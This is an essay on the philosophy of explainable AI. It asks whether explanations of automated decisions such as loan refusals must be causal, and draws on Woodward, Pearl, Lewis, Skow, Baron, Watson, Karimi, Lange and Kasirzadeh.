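# Must explanations of automated decisions be causal? Key predictors, causal stories and causal knowledge of a domain

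## What is being explained, and what makes an explanation causal

An automated decision is a decision about a person or a case that a computer model makes, or that rests mainly on a model's output. Lenders, employers, universities, police forces and hospitals all take decisions in this way, and people who come off badly often want to know why. Explainable AI, a field that computer scientists share with philosophers, tries to supply answers. Its members have not agreed on what an answer must contain. Some hold that every relevant explanation cites causes. Others think that a mathematical fact, a rule, the lender's reasons or a bare list of the strongest predictors can explain too. (A predictor is a variable whose value helps to forecast an outcome, whether or not it causes that outcome.)

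Suppose a loan applicant has an income of $75,000 a year and $25,000 in savings. The lender's model scores her by adding her income to five times her savings, which comes to 200,000. The lender approves anyone who scores 225,000 or more, so it refuses her, and she asks why. The score, the threshold and the applicant are lightly adapted from Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), *Algorithmic Recourse*, a paper on what people can do to turn an unfavourable automated decision into a favourable one.

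### Four questions in one

Her "why?" is ambiguous. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, treats an explanation, to a first approximation, as an answer to a why-question. Philosophers call what needs explaining the explanandum (plural explananda) and what explains it the explanans. In his example, someone asks why a window shattered and hears that a rock hit it. The explanandum is fairly clear in that case, but with the loan there are at least four candidates.

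She may be asking why the model's output for these two inputs was 200,000. For this model, the formula and the two inputs are enough to answer that. A deep neural network also computes a definite function of its inputs, but the function has too many terms for anyone to read an answer off it. Much of explainable AI exists for that reason.

She may instead mean the lender's decision to act on the output. Somebody chose 225,000 as the cut-off, and somebody chose to base the decision on the score without a second look at the file. With a cut-off of 200,000, her score of 200,000 would have led to an approval, so even a perfect account of the arithmetic would not explain the lender's decision.

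Or she may ask why training produced a model that multiplies savings by five and not by two. The answer depends on the loans the lender had on record, the information the engineers chose to include, and how they fitted the formula to that information.

Another thing to explain is repayment, the event that the model predicts. Why someone in her position would fail to repay is a question about wages, rents, illness and layoffs, and it would make sense even if nobody had ever built a model. But once the lender refuses her the loan, nobody can observe whether she would have repaid it. An explanation can then only concern a pattern among earlier borrowers, or what would probably have happened if she had received the loan.

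An answer to one of these can be useless for another, and the word "causal" does not separate them, since all four have causes. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) defines causal understanding as correctly identifying which inputs caused a model to give one output rather than another. He distinguishes this from understanding how the features behind the inputs, such as income and postcode, affect each other in a real society, and from knowing what a person has the power to change.

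The explanandum does not determine what the explanation must draw on, though. Räz classifies explanations by what they explain and what they explain it with, and training can play either role. Räz thinks an applicant may ask only about a model's output, while the best answer may still have to draw on how the model works or how the engineers fitted it. Räz therefore sees a confusion in the claim, sometimes made, that applicants have no interest in a model's inner workings.

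A why-question often also carries a contrast. The answer to "Why did Adam eat the apple?" depends on whether the puzzle is that Adam ate it and nobody else did, or that he ate the apple rather than the pie. Our applicant could want to know why she was refused rather than approved, why she scored lower than her neighbour, or why this year's model scored her lower than last year's. Räz doubts that every explanation needs a contrast, and her lender's formula supports his doubt because it is short enough to give her in full.

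### Fitting a model to past cases

Engineers usually build a model like the lender's by supervised learning. The lender collects records of past loans, each with the inputs known at the time (income, savings) and the later outcome (repaid or not). Engineers pick a family of formulas with adjustable numbers, here weights for income and savings. A loss function measures how far a formula's predictions fall from the recorded outcomes, and an optimisation procedure gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. The engineers hold back part of the data, the test set, and try the fitted formula on it. If the formula predicts well for these borrowers, whose records were not used in the fitting, they say that the model generalises.

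The formula can be fitted without anyone knowing why people repay. The loss falls whenever the formula picks up on something that varies with repayment, whether that is a cause of repayment or another effect of the same cause. A barometer predicts storms well, although low atmospheric pressure produces both the reading and the storm, and changing the reading would not stop the storm.

Pearl (2009) argues in *Causal inference in statistics* that standard statistical methods forecast well only while the conditions that generated the data stay the same. In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) warn anyone explaining a prediction that an algorithm may in effect be tracking a variable missing from its inputs, using one of those inputs as a stand-in. That input will then look important, but acting on it may achieve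 nothing.

### Causes and interventions

The claim that savings predict repayment without causing it depends on what "causing" means. Most of this literature relies on an account that starts from a commonsense idea. *Causation and Manipulability*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says roughly that if C causes E, then changing C in the right way should change E. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl made this idea precise. On Woodward's 2003 definition, which Baron adopts, X directly causes Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X changes Y, or Y's probability distribution, while the other variables in the set stay at fixed values. The broader notion of causing drops the condition on the other variables, so X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y or its probability.

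The account now depends on what counts as an "intervention". An intervention on X must not affect Y except through X, a requirement that Woodward and a co-author state as four conditions. A charity that wants to find out whether savings affect repayment might set some borrowers' savings at $31,000.

- The charity's action must settle those savings completely, overriding the borrowers' own habits.
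- It must not reach repayment by another road. A pay rise would fail here, because it lifts savings but also leaves more money each month for the instalments.
- Nothing that affects repayment by another road may determine the charity's action. If the charity favours people with steady jobs, the test is spoiled. If it draws names by lot, it is safe on this count.
- The other causes of repayment must stay as they were, apart from any that lie on the path through savings.

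The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of what goes wrong otherwise. In one, a drug does nothing, but patients who take it recover more often because being given it has a placebo effect. In another, an experimenter checks the atmospheric pressure before setting a barometer dial by hand, so the dial still matches the storms.

This definition is circular, as critics have long complained, because to intervene on something is already to cause it to change. It therefore cannot reduce causal facts to non-causal ones. It is still informative, because testing whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge about the intervention and about other routes to Y, but not prior knowledge of whether X causes Y. Otherwise, we could not learn about causes from experiments. Critics have also complained that the account makes causation depend on human abilities, but it need not. The moon's gravity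 causes the tides because the tides would differ under a suitable change in that gravity, even if nobody can make that change.

On this account an omission can be a cause, which matters for decisions made by software. A gardener's failure to water a plant causes its death because watering would have changed the outcome, even though no energy passed from the gardener to the plant. By the same reasoning, a blank field on a loan application can cause a refusal. It is harder to count omissions as causes under rival theories that require a physical process between cause and effect.

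### Seeing and doing

Pearl's tool for representing causes is the structural causal model. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim, 2026) restates its four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; observed variables; a function that determines each observed variable from its direct causes and background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. A diagram usually accompanies the functions, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

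These equations have a direction. Pearl gives the example of a disease X and a symptom Y, with y = βx + u, where u covers everything else that affects the symptom. As a structural equation, this means that the disease helps determine the symptom and not the reverse, even though algebra allows the equation to be rearranged with x on the left. The missing arrow from Y to X amounts to a claim that treating the symptom would not affect the disease. Pearl stresses that the assumptions are in the missing arrows, because an arrow only allows for an influence, while a missing arrow rules one out.

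For the lending example, the domain (the part of the world the model makes predictions about, here borrowers and repayment) has this structure:

- income = U₁
- savings = 0.3 × income + U₂
- repayment = f(income, U₃)

The three U's are independent background factors. U₁ averages 85,000 and U₂ averages 2,500, so the average applicant has an income of 85,000, savings of 28,000 and a score of exactly 225,000. "Repayment" means whether a person would repay if the lender gave her the money. Income causes repayment. Savings are absent from the last equation, so they don't cause repayment, but they predict it because both depend on income.

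The averages and the repayment link are additions for illustration. In Karimi and colleagues' example, people also save 30 per cent of their income plus a personal remainder, but the remainder averages zero and mean income is 100,000. The 2,500 is the amount their applicant has beyond the 30 per cent. After a raise, the same applicant has an income of 85,000 and savings of 28,000. Their example stops at the lender's decision and has no repayment variable.

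Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention as a change to a model's equations. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. P(Y | do(X = x)) is then calculated as the probability of Y in the altered model. It can differ a good deal from P(Y | X = x), which is the probability of Y in the original model among the cases where X is observed to equal x.

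For example, suppose half the applicants earn 75,000 and half earn 95,000, and everyone's remainder is exactly 2,500. The two groups then have savings of 25,000 and 31,000. Suppose also that 80 per cent of the lower earners and 90 per cent of the higher earners would repay.

| Savings | Repayment rate among people who have this amount | Repayment rate if an intervention gave everyone this amount |
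|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 80% | 85% |
| 31,000 | 90% | 85% |

The middle column rises because anyone with 31,000 in savings is a high earner. The right-hand column is flat because the intervention makes savings independent of income. Whatever amount of savings it sets, half the population still earns 75,000 and half 95,000, so the column stays at 85, the average of 80 and 90.

The lender's records contain only the middle column. A rival model in which savings cause repayment, and income matters only through savings, would fit those records equally well but predict 90 per cent in the bottom right-hand cell. More data of the same sort could not decide between the two models. Pearl's general rule is that "behind every causal conclusion there must lie some causal assumption" that observation alone cannot test. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, likewise describe their subject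 as the study of what interventions bring about, which needs assumptions beyond those of ordinary association. The lending example stipulates that savings have no direct effect on repayment. For real borrowers that may well be false, since savings can carry a household through a bad month.

### The model and the domain

The example therefore contains two causal systems, and they have different arrows.

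```
In the model:    income entry  →  score  ←  savings entry
In the domain:   savings  ←  income  →  repayment
```

Adding 1,000 to the savings entry in the model, with the income entry unchanged, raises the score by 5,000, but adding 1,000 to someone's actual savings does not change her chance of repaying. Income and savings are also unconnected inside the model, while in the domain a raise tends to increase savings. Plečko and colleagues give a similar loan example. Their lender approves a loan when income exceeds expenditure by a fixed amount. In the domain, higher income increases expenditure, but nobody could learn this from the approval rule.

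The evidence for the two diagrams also differs. Anyone with access to the model can quickly intervene on it by changing an entry and running it again. Intervening on people's incomes and savings is slow and expensive, and sometimes not allowed.

The lender's model can put weight on savings even if savings have no effect on repayment, because savings in the two-group population are an exact function of income. The score is therefore 2.5 × income + 12,500, and the rule "approve at 225,000" selects the same people as "approve incomes of 85,000 or more" or "approve savings of 28,000 or more". The three rules are equally accurate, so the fitting procedure has no basis in the data for choosing between them. If savings followed income more loosely, and the lender knew each income exactly and had plenty of records, a suitable fitting procedure would push the weight on savings towards zero. Real lenders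 seldom have such complete information. A payslip covers one month or one year, and savings carry some information about income in earlier years.

The two systems are also connected, because the money in the applicant's account determines the savings entry on her form, and that entry affects the score. By the interventionist definition, her low savings are therefore a cause of the refusal, but they are not a cause of any failure to repay. "Your savings were too low" is a correct causal answer if she asked about the output or the lender's decision, but it is wrong if she asked what makes people like her default.

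## The claim that every relevant explanation is causal

"Your savings were too low" names a cause of the refusal. Some writers think that any good answer to the applicant has to do something of the kind, but "every relevant explanation is causal" can mean at least four things:

- To explain an event is to give information about what caused it.
- Researchers in explainable AI can leave non-causal explanations aside.
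- Nobody understands why a model produced an output without a true belief about what caused that output.
- The questions that explainable AI tries to answer are all questions about a causal model.

The arguments for these claims differ a good deal, and someone could accept one of them and reject the rest.

### From laws to causes

In the middle of the twentieth century, the leading philosophical account of explanation did not require causes. Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from premises that include at least one general law, though he had a separate version for laws that give only probabilities. If we let the lender's rule stand in for a law of nature, we can explain the refusal this way: the lender refuses everyone who scores under 225,000, and this applicant scored 200,000, so the lender refuses her.

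The best-known counterexample to Hempel's account is a flagpole. Suppose the pole is 10 metres tall and the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, we can deduce that the shadow is 10 metres long, and this deduction seems to explain the shadow's length. But we can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length, the sun's position and the same law. Hempel's conditions treat the two deductions alike, yet nobody thinks that the pole is 10 metres tall because its shadow is 10 metres long. The obvious difference is that the pole causes the shadow by blocking the light, while the shadow has no effect on the pole.

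Anyone who knows the lender's formula can also use it to work out the applicant's savings from her score of 200,000 and her income of 75,000: (200,000 − 75,000) / 5 = 25,000. But her score doesn't explain why she has that much saved.

Cases like these convinced many philosophers that explanations follow the direction of causation. But the flagpole case shows only that a deduction from laws can fail to explain, and suggests that what is missing here is a cause. It leaves open whether something other than a cause might explain in other cases.

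Wesley Salmon, who built one of the main causal accounts after Hempel, distinguished modal, epistemic and ontic conceptions of explanation. On a modal conception, we explain an event by showing that it had to happen, given other circumstances. Salmon held an ontic conception, on which an explanation places an event in the causal structure of the world, whether or not this makes the event look inevitable.

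### Lewis on causal histories

David Lewis took a similar view in *Causal Explanation* (1986), writing that "to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history". Lewis thought that Salmon connected explanation with causation in much the same way, though the two had very different theories of causation.

Lewis's argument starts from the size of causal histories. A car crash has an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and an oncoming car among its causes. Each of these has its own causes, and so on, perhaps without end. Nobody could state the whole history, so someone who asks why an event happened is asking for some information about that history, and every answer is partial. People who pick out the tyre, the drink or the driver's upbringing as "the" cause may agree about what happened and differ only about which part of the history matters for their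 purposes.

Lewis then argues that someone can give information about an event's causal history without naming a cause. If someone asks why a CIA man was there when His Excellency dropped dead, "just coincidence" is an answer, because it rules out a plot in the recent history of the event. Even a doctor who says that opium puts people to sleep by its "dormitive virtue" gives a little information, because this rules out the possibility that opium is inert and that the merchants secretly slip each patient a real sedative.

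With such a broad notion of information, Lewis can deal with apparent counterexamples. He considers three:

- A beam of light passes through a point C inside a block of glass because C lies on the quickest path between the points where the beam enters and leaves. Which path is quickest depends partly on glass that the light has not yet reached, and that glass cannot have caused it to reach C. Lewis doubts that this explains anything. If it does, he says, the reason is that a listener who knows some optics can infer something about the glass that the light crossed before C.
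- A collapsing star stops because the laws of physics allow no more collapsed state, although nothing pushes back against the collapse. Lewis counts this as negative information: the stopping had no causes except the causes of the collapse itself.
- Walt is immune to smallpox because he has antibodies. Having antibodies doesn't cause his immunity, since it *is* his immunity. Lewis agrees that this explains something without describing a causal history. But what it explains is the fact that something or other protects Walt, and he does not count that fact as an event.

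Lewis's reply about Walt limits his thesis to events. The thesis therefore applies to why the lender's computer produced the number 200,000 on a particular day, but not to why 75,000 plus five times 25,000 makes 200,000, which is not an event. In his encyclopedia entry *Causal explanation*, Bradford Skow agrees that only events have causal explanations, and adds that at least some mathematical facts appear to have explanations of another kind.

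Even for events, Lewis may count too many answers as explanations. Skow states Lewis's test more exactly: an answer gives information about an event's causes if it rules out at least one complete hypothesis about what all the causes were. If somebody breaks a window with a baseball bat, "The window broke because there are no ghosts" passes the test, since it rules out every hypothesis on which ghosts helped. A defender of Lewis can reply that this answer only sounds false because it gives us no new information. Skow's harder case is radioactive decay. If it has no cause, then "this atom decayed because its decay was uncaused" also passes. The listener might not have known that the decay was uncaused, but this looks more like a reason to think that the decay has no explanation.

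Lewis's broad test also helps the lender. "Our model does not use your postcode" rules out every hypothesis on which the postcode on the form helped to cause the refusal, so by Lewis's test it partly explains the refusal. Lewis would not call it a good explanation, because he thinks a true explanation can still contain too little or fail to address what the listener wants to know. But his thesis excludes few of the answers a lender might give, so anyone who wants lenders to say more needs a further argument.

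On James Woodward's stricter, interventionist account, a causal explanation must tell us something about the conditions under which the event would have been different. Talk of ghosts does not meet this requirement. Skow suspects that the requirement is too strict, and gives another example of a broken window. A man swings the bat while his confederates, unknown to us, stand ready to break the window in exactly the same way if he departs from the plan. "It broke because he hit it" is surely a causal explanation, but the window would have broken in the same way if he had been stopped.

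Skow also has his own defence of the causal view. In *Levels of Reasons and Causal Explanation* (2016), he proposes that the reasons why an event occurred are its causes, and that many supposed counterexamples mix up two levels of reasons, the reasons why the event occurred and the reasons why those were reasons. In the loan case, the savings entry of 25,000 would be a reason why the computer produced a failing score, and the formula would be a reason why that entry mattered. On this view, the formula does not have to be a cause for the causal view to be true. Skow uses this distinction against equilibrium explanations and against the mathematical examples of the philosopher Marc Lange.

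Other philosophers remain unconvinced. *There May Yet Be Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)* defends some of the counterexamples against an argument by Skow, which it says relies on an overly permissive theory of causal explanation.

### Leaving other explanations out

Some writers on explainable AI discuss only causal explanation without arguing that no other kind exists. Tim Miller does so in an influential survey of social science research on explanation. *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (Kasirzadeh 2019) quotes a passage in which Miller gives his reason, which is that accounts in philosophy and psychology stress the importance of causes. He acknowledges that people have defined non-causal explanation, but places it outside the scope of his paper and says that it raises different challenges for explainable AI. Kasirzadeh thinks Miller "entirely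 dismisses" non-causal explanation. That seems a bit harsh, because an author can call a topic out of scope without denying that it matters.

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, give more of an argument. They sort explanations by how much of the causal chain behind an event they cover. Full scientific explanations cover a lot and may appeal to general laws, while everyday explanations give the reasons a particular fact came about. People who call for explainable AI want to understand a particular thing, such as one decision or one trained model. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that everyday explanations are enough, and that these require at most the causal relationships among the variables in a given model.

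This is a reasonable argument for leaving out general laws, but it can't justify leaving out non-causal explanations, because both kinds of explanation in the classification were already causal. Little else in their paper depends on restricting explanations to causal ones, though. Their main complaint is that explainable AI mostly produces simplified approximations of models, which mislead anyone who doesn't know where the approximation fails. That complaint would still hold if some good explanations were non-causal.

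Kasirzadeh shows what a narrow scope can miss. An algorithm rejects a job applicant named Nora, who wants to know why. Existing methods can identify which of her features caused the rejection or correlated with it. Nora may also want to know what the algorithm was optimising, since a company with expensive staff turnover might define a good employee as one who stays a long time. She could also ask about the statistical assumptions behind the training, the role of the training data, and which facts about her the algorithm could take as input.

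Some of the answers to these further questions would be causal too. For example, somebody chose length of stay as the target, and that choice affected what happened to Nora. So the list shows that an explanation needs more than the causal relationships among a model's variables, but it doesn't yet show that any of the missing answers are non-causal.

### Understanding why

Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) want more than a restriction of scope. In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, they argue for "causability", a term from earlier work by Holzinger and colleagues. Causability measures how well an explanation brings a human expert to a chosen level of causal understanding. An explanation scores well if it works in the setting where the expert will use it, takes her little effort and leaves her satisfied.

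Chou and colleagues begin their argument with methods that explain a finished model by approximating its predictions near the case in question. They say that such methods compute correlations between features and predictions, and that failing to separate correlation from causation can lead to poor or wrong explanations. They also observe that people tend to think in terms of cause and effect, and conclude that causability should be a necessary condition of explanations that humans can understand.

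The premises support a weaker conclusion. Confusing correlation with causation spoils an explanation, but someone who reports a correlation as a correlation hasn't confused the two. It also matters which causes an explanation leaves out. Chou and colleagues mention deep learning models that learned to detect a metal token that technicians use in X-ray imaging. A doctor who learns this has learned a cause of the model's output, though not a cause of the patient's disease.

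Baron supplies a philosophical premise that would give Chou and colleagues the conclusion they want, at least for models. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. One goal of explainable AI is to help people understand why a model produced the output behind a decision about them.
2. A person understands why something happened only if she truly believes, of some cause, that it brought the thing about.
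3. So explainable AI reaches this goal only if it puts people in a position to have true beliefs about what caused the output.

Baron says that philosophers generally agree on the second step. He also distinguishes understanding from the feeling of understanding, in response to the suggestion that an explanation is good enough once the user finds it satisfying. An explanation can satisfy someone because it is familiar or because it presents a clear plan of action. Understanding involves true beliefs and an ability to draw correct inferences, including about similar cases.

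In the second step, Baron requires the person to believe "that for some q, q caused p". Read literally, this would be satisfied if the applicant believed only that something caused her refusal. Baron must want more than this, because he describes causal understanding as correctly identifying particular inputs as causes. His wording also covers things that have no causes, such as mathematical theorems. A mathematician who has followed a proof can understand why a theorem is true, so the premise needs to be restricted to events, as Lewis's thesis is.

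With these repairs the premise is plausible, and it doesn't ask for much. Baron distinguishes partial causal understanding, which requires only one correctly identified cause, from full causal understanding, which requires all of them and no mistakes. The applicant has partial understanding as soon as she knows that her savings entry pulled her score down. She need not know anything about why borrowers repay. (Baron goes on to ask how well counterfactual explanations do by this standard, and finds that they give causal understanding but not reliably the full kind.)

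The premise is also about what the person believes, so it does not require the explanation to use particular words. A lender could send her only the formula, and if she already knows that the lender's software applies it to the numbers on her form, she can work out the causes herself.

### Watson on what the field is asking

In *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, Watson (2022) goes further and claims that all interpretable machine learning is causal. ("Interpretable machine learning" is largely another name for explainable AI.) In his example, a model diagnoses a patient, Jack, with a rare disease. Jack has no outward symptoms, the treatment is dangerous, and the software company tells him only that he should accept the diagnosis because the model is very accurate. Watson thinks that Jack needs a causal account of why the model made this prediction.

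Watson's argument has a premise about the field and a premise about explanation. He says that researchers are always, more or less explicitly, asking why a model predicted one outcome rather than another for a given input. He then says that a successful answer has to meet three conditions that he takes from Woodward. For the loan applicant, they come to this:

- The formula must be at least approximately accurate, and so must the recorded inputs and output.
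- The formula must yield 200,000 when an intervention sets the entries to 75,000 and 25,000.
- Some possible intervention must set the entries to other values, and the formula must correctly give the different output that would result. Raising the savings entry to 30,000 does this, because the score is then 225,000.

He argues that the popular methods all try to meet such conditions, whether they produce rules, importance scores or counterfactuals. If the model would not have diagnosed a patient who differed from Jack only in having a lower heart rate, then Jack's heart rate is causally responsible for the prediction.

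For a fixed formula, however, intervening on the inputs is just doing another calculation, so any two correct calculations with different results will satisfy the conditions. One could equally describe the two calculations as mathematics, and Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, interprets explainable AI in non-causal terms. Watson's premise about the field is also open to doubt, because Räz denies that every explanation needs a contrast, and the applicant might ask about training rather than about the output for a particular input.

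Watson's claim also doesn't settle which system Jack is asking about. In his doctoral thesis, *Explaining Black Box Algorithms*, Watson (2021) distinguishes the model from the domain in this case too, since Jack's heart rate may explain the prediction but be only a proxy for the biological mechanism that drives the disease.

### Karimi's theorems

Karimi (2026) defends the most ambitious version of the claim in *Position*, which describes explainable AI as "causality in disguise" and offers proofs. He thinks researchers in the field keep disagreeing because they have neglected the standard that would settle their disputes, the true structural causal model of the relevant system. He sorts their work under six questions, two for each of three subjects, and calls an answer "accurate and complete" if it exactly matches what the true causal model predicts.

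| Subject | Questions | What an accurate and complete answer must match |
|---|---|---|
| Data | What explains the distribution of the data? What underlying factors generate it? | The true distribution and the true generating factors |
| Model | How does the model transform inputs into outputs? How do its internal mechanisms function? | The true effects of changing inputs, and the true internal structure |
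| Decision | Why this decision for this input? Why would it differ if the input had been different? | What would truly have happened in this very case |

His first theorem is that the true causal model is enough to answer all six questions accurately and completely. The theorem assumes, among other things, that there are no causal loops and no unmeasured common causes. The proof relies on the familiar fact that a structural causal model determines the distribution of the data, the effect of every intervention and the answer to every counterfactual question. For instance, to find out how a 10,000 raise would have affected the loan applicant, we infer from her income and savings that her personal remainder is 2,500, change her income to 85,000, and recalculate. Her savings would then be 28,000 and her score 225,000.

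This is correct, but a person can have a model that implies every answer and still understand very little. Karimi accepts this, noting that people cannot follow billions of low-level components in a neural network, and that even a perfect causal model of pixels would not help anyone until somebody translated it into more familiar concepts.

The necessity theorem is more surprising at first sight. Karimi claims that any model that departs from the true one, in a single equation or in the distribution of its background variables, will fail to answer at least one of the six questions accurately and completely. He gets there with the help of an assumption that the six questions are "separating", which means that for any two different causal models under consideration, at least one question receives different answers from them. The reasoning is then very short:

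1. Take any model that differs from the true one.
2. By the assumption, the two models give different answers to at least one question.
3. By the definition, the true model's answer is the accurate and complete one.
4. So the other model gets that question wrong.

These steps do not use anything specific to causation. We could define the correct answer to any question about telephone numbers as the one in the true directory, and assume that any two directories give different answers to at least one of our questions. It would follow that every faulty directory gets some number wrong. Causation enters Karimi's argument through the definition of a good answer as one that agrees with a causal model. People who believe in non-causal explanations will reject this definition, and the theorem gives them no reason to accept it.

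The separating assumption is also stronger than it looks. Karimi defends it for models that match on all observational data but differ in the direction of an arrow, since an intervention would reveal the difference. But suppose we measure the applicant's personal remainder in cents, and divide it by 100 in the equation for savings. The equation and the distribution of the background variable have both changed, but every prediction about income, savings and repayment stays the same. Either the assumption excludes pairs of models like this, or a change of units counts as an error on the question about underlying factors.

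Even if we grant all of this, the theorem shows only that a wrong model gives a wrong answer to at least one question, not that every explanation requires the whole true model. In the lending example, the rival model, in which savings cause repayment and income matters only through savings, is false. It gives wrong answers about what would happen to repayment if somebody changed people's savings. But if we add the lender's formula to both models, the rival correctly implies that the applicant's score is 200,000, that a savings entry of 30,000 would have brought it to 225,000, and that a 10,000 raise would have done the same. So someone who is badly wrong about why people repay can still give the applicant a good explanation of her refusal.

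In his longer proof, Karimi considers the questions one at a time. On how a model transforms inputs into outputs, he warns that without causal information we have only statistical associations, which hidden common causes may distort. This is a real danger for someone who has only past records of inputs and outputs, but not for anyone who can freely run a fixed, deterministic model, because, as Watson points out in his thesis, no hidden common cause can then interfere.

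Karimi anticipates the objection that his results are empty. He replies that they define a normative ideal, and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, which picks the most probable outcome for each input and so makes the fewest possible errors. Engineers rarely have this classifier, but they can think of their work as an attempt to approach it. Karimi says researchers can likewise treat practical methods of explanation as attempts to approximate the causal model. He admits that learning such a model from data is very hard, but thinks the field would do better to tackle that problem openly than to keep inventing methods it cannot evaluate.

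The comparison with the Bayes optimal classifier is helpful, but it assumes the point in dispute. People who build classifiers agree that errors are bad, so they share the standard by which that classifier is ideal. People in explainable AI disagree about what the standard should be.

Karimi also concedes that correlation-based explanations, such as lists of important features, may suffice when the aim is only to detect patterns, biases or anomalies and not to intervene. How much causal grounding an explanation needs, he says, depends on what the person wants to do with it. This seems right, but it fits poorly with his main claim. It implies that an explanation can be good enough for its purpose without being accurate and complete in Karimi's sense, and the theorems concern only explanations that are accurate and complete.

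### Claims and choices of scope

Lewis's thesis and Baron's premise are claims that could turn out to be false. Lewis's thesis would be false if an explanation of an event gave no information about its causes, and Baron's premise would be false if a person understood why a model produced an output but had no true belief about any of the output's causes. Miller, like Mittelstadt and colleagues, has instead chosen what to write about. Nobody can refute that choice, although critics like Kasirzadeh can object that it leaves out something people need.

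Watson and Karimi both mix substantive claims with stipulations. Watson makes a substantive claim about what researchers are asking, but once he has fixed their question and adopted Woodward's conditions, the answers are unsurprisingly causal. Karimi's substantive claim is that a causal model sets the standard for every good answer, but he builds this into a definition, so his theorems cannot support it.

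None of the defensible substantive claims requires the lender to know what makes people repay. Lewis would accept "Our model does not use your postcode" as an explanation, but Baron would reject it because it names no cause. "You would have passed with 30,000 in savings" would satisfy Lewis, Baron and Watson, and the lender can work it out from the formula alone.

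## Explanations that are not causal

Lewis and Skow defend the causal view only for events, so things other than events could still have non-causal explanations. Some philosophers think that even events can have them. Their best-known example comes from Marc Lange's *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (2013). A mother tries to divide 23 whole strawberries equally among her three children and fails because 23 is not divisible by three.

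A description of which strawberry the mother handed to which child would be true, but it would suggest that a more patient mother might have succeeded. For Lange, the arithmetical fact explains her failure because it is necessary in a stronger sense than causal laws are. Gravity could have been weaker, but even then 23 would not have been divisible by three. Lange allows a non-causal explanation to mention causes, and her having 23 strawberries is surely one of the causes of her failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* groups the case with others in which mathematics shows why something is possible or impossible, such as arranging 81 stamps in a nine-by-nine square.

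Critics object that the arithmetic applies only because of ordinary causal facts about strawberries, which do not merge or multiply while being handed out. Skow argues in *Are There Non-Causal Explanations (of Particular Events)?* that several well-known examples of supposedly non-causal explanations are in fact causal. His distinction between levels of reasons suggests that having 23 strawberries is a reason why the mother failed, and the arithmetic is a reason why that number mattered.

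Craver and Povich, in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object for a different reason that Lange's account does not rule out explanations that run in the wrong direction. Suppose the mother shared her strawberries equally among three children. We can deduce, with the same arithmetic, that she did not have 23. But the equal sharing doesn't explain why she did not have 23, just as the length of a flagpole's shadow doesn't explain the flagpole's height. The explanation may be that the shop had only 21 left.

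Other candidates for non-causal explanation rely on an optimum. Suppose crows open shellfish by dropping them on rocks, and a shell takes 20 drops to break from two metres, five drops from five metres and four drops from ten metres. To break a shell, a crow then climbs a total of 40 metres if it drops from two metres, 25 if it drops from five and 40 if it drops from ten. If the crows drop shells from about five metres, a biologist can explain this by saying that it takes the least effort, without tracing how the habit spread. Kasirzadeh cites work on explanations of this type by Angela Potochnik and Collin Rice, including Rice's paper *Moving Beyond Causes*. But natural selection or trial and error has to move the crows towards the optimum, and both are causal processes. We can infer from the optimum that the crows would have ended up near five metres from many different starting points.

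### Dependence without causation

If there are non-causal explanations, a popular view is that they, like causal ones, describe dependence. In *Some Varieties of Non-Causal Explanation* (2018), Woodward explores ways of loosening his own account. An explanation would still have to say what would have happened if things had been different, but it need not describe interventions and could rest on mathematical or conceptual truths. Alexander Reutlinger has also extended the account from causal dependence to dependence in general. Emmerson, in *A Defence of Manipulationist Noncausal Explanation*, keeps the word "intervention" but applies it to non-causal dependence too.

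Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, make the more limited proposal that the causal requirement be dropped for explanations of regularities. Their example is Kleiber's law, according to which an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly with the three-quarter power of its body mass. Lewis's thesis is about explaining events, and a regularity is not an event, so someone could accept both the proposal and the thesis.

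The strawberry example doesn't fit this picture neatly. With 24 strawberries, each of the three children would have had eight, and anyone can bring that about by adding a strawberry, which is an intervention in the ordinary causal sense. But no intervention could reveal how the outcome depends on the arithmetic. To state that dependence, we would have to say what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by three, and it is hard to know what that means.

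### Nora and the mathematics of training

Kasirzadeh applies these ideas to Nora, the job applicant whom an algorithm rejected. Existing methods try to answer two of Nora's questions, about which features caused the rejection and which correlated with it. Kasirzadeh thinks that answering Nora's other three questions, about how the algorithm was trained, what data it was trained on and the choice of measurable features, also requires non-causal facts about mathematical structure, statistics and optimisation. The result is a hierarchy of explanations, from the most general to the most particular. Each level raises its own questions about whether the decision was acceptable.

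| Level | What the answer cites | What Nora could go on to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The algorithm works only with features that someone has turned into numbers | Can numbers capture everything relevant about a candidate? |
| Statistical and optimality | Training minimised an error across many past cases | Why should facts about a group settle the case of one person? |
| Correlational | Certain features vary with rejection | Why does ethnicity, say, correlate with rejection? |
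| Causal | Certain features brought the rejection about | Do the assumptions of the causal method hold here? |
| Example-based | Aron, whose CV was similar but who had stayed longer in his jobs, was successful | Were the training examples appropriate and inclusive? |

Kasirzadeh supports the mathematical levels with several comparisons. Insurers set premiums using the law of large numbers, under which the average of many independent cases tends to fall close to the expected value. A hospital's nurses get particular shifts partly because a program solved an optimisation problem. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, a way of calculating how each weight affects the error, and its equations follow from the chain rule of calculus. Kasirzadeh argues that such facts help determine the outcome, so a full explanation has to include them.

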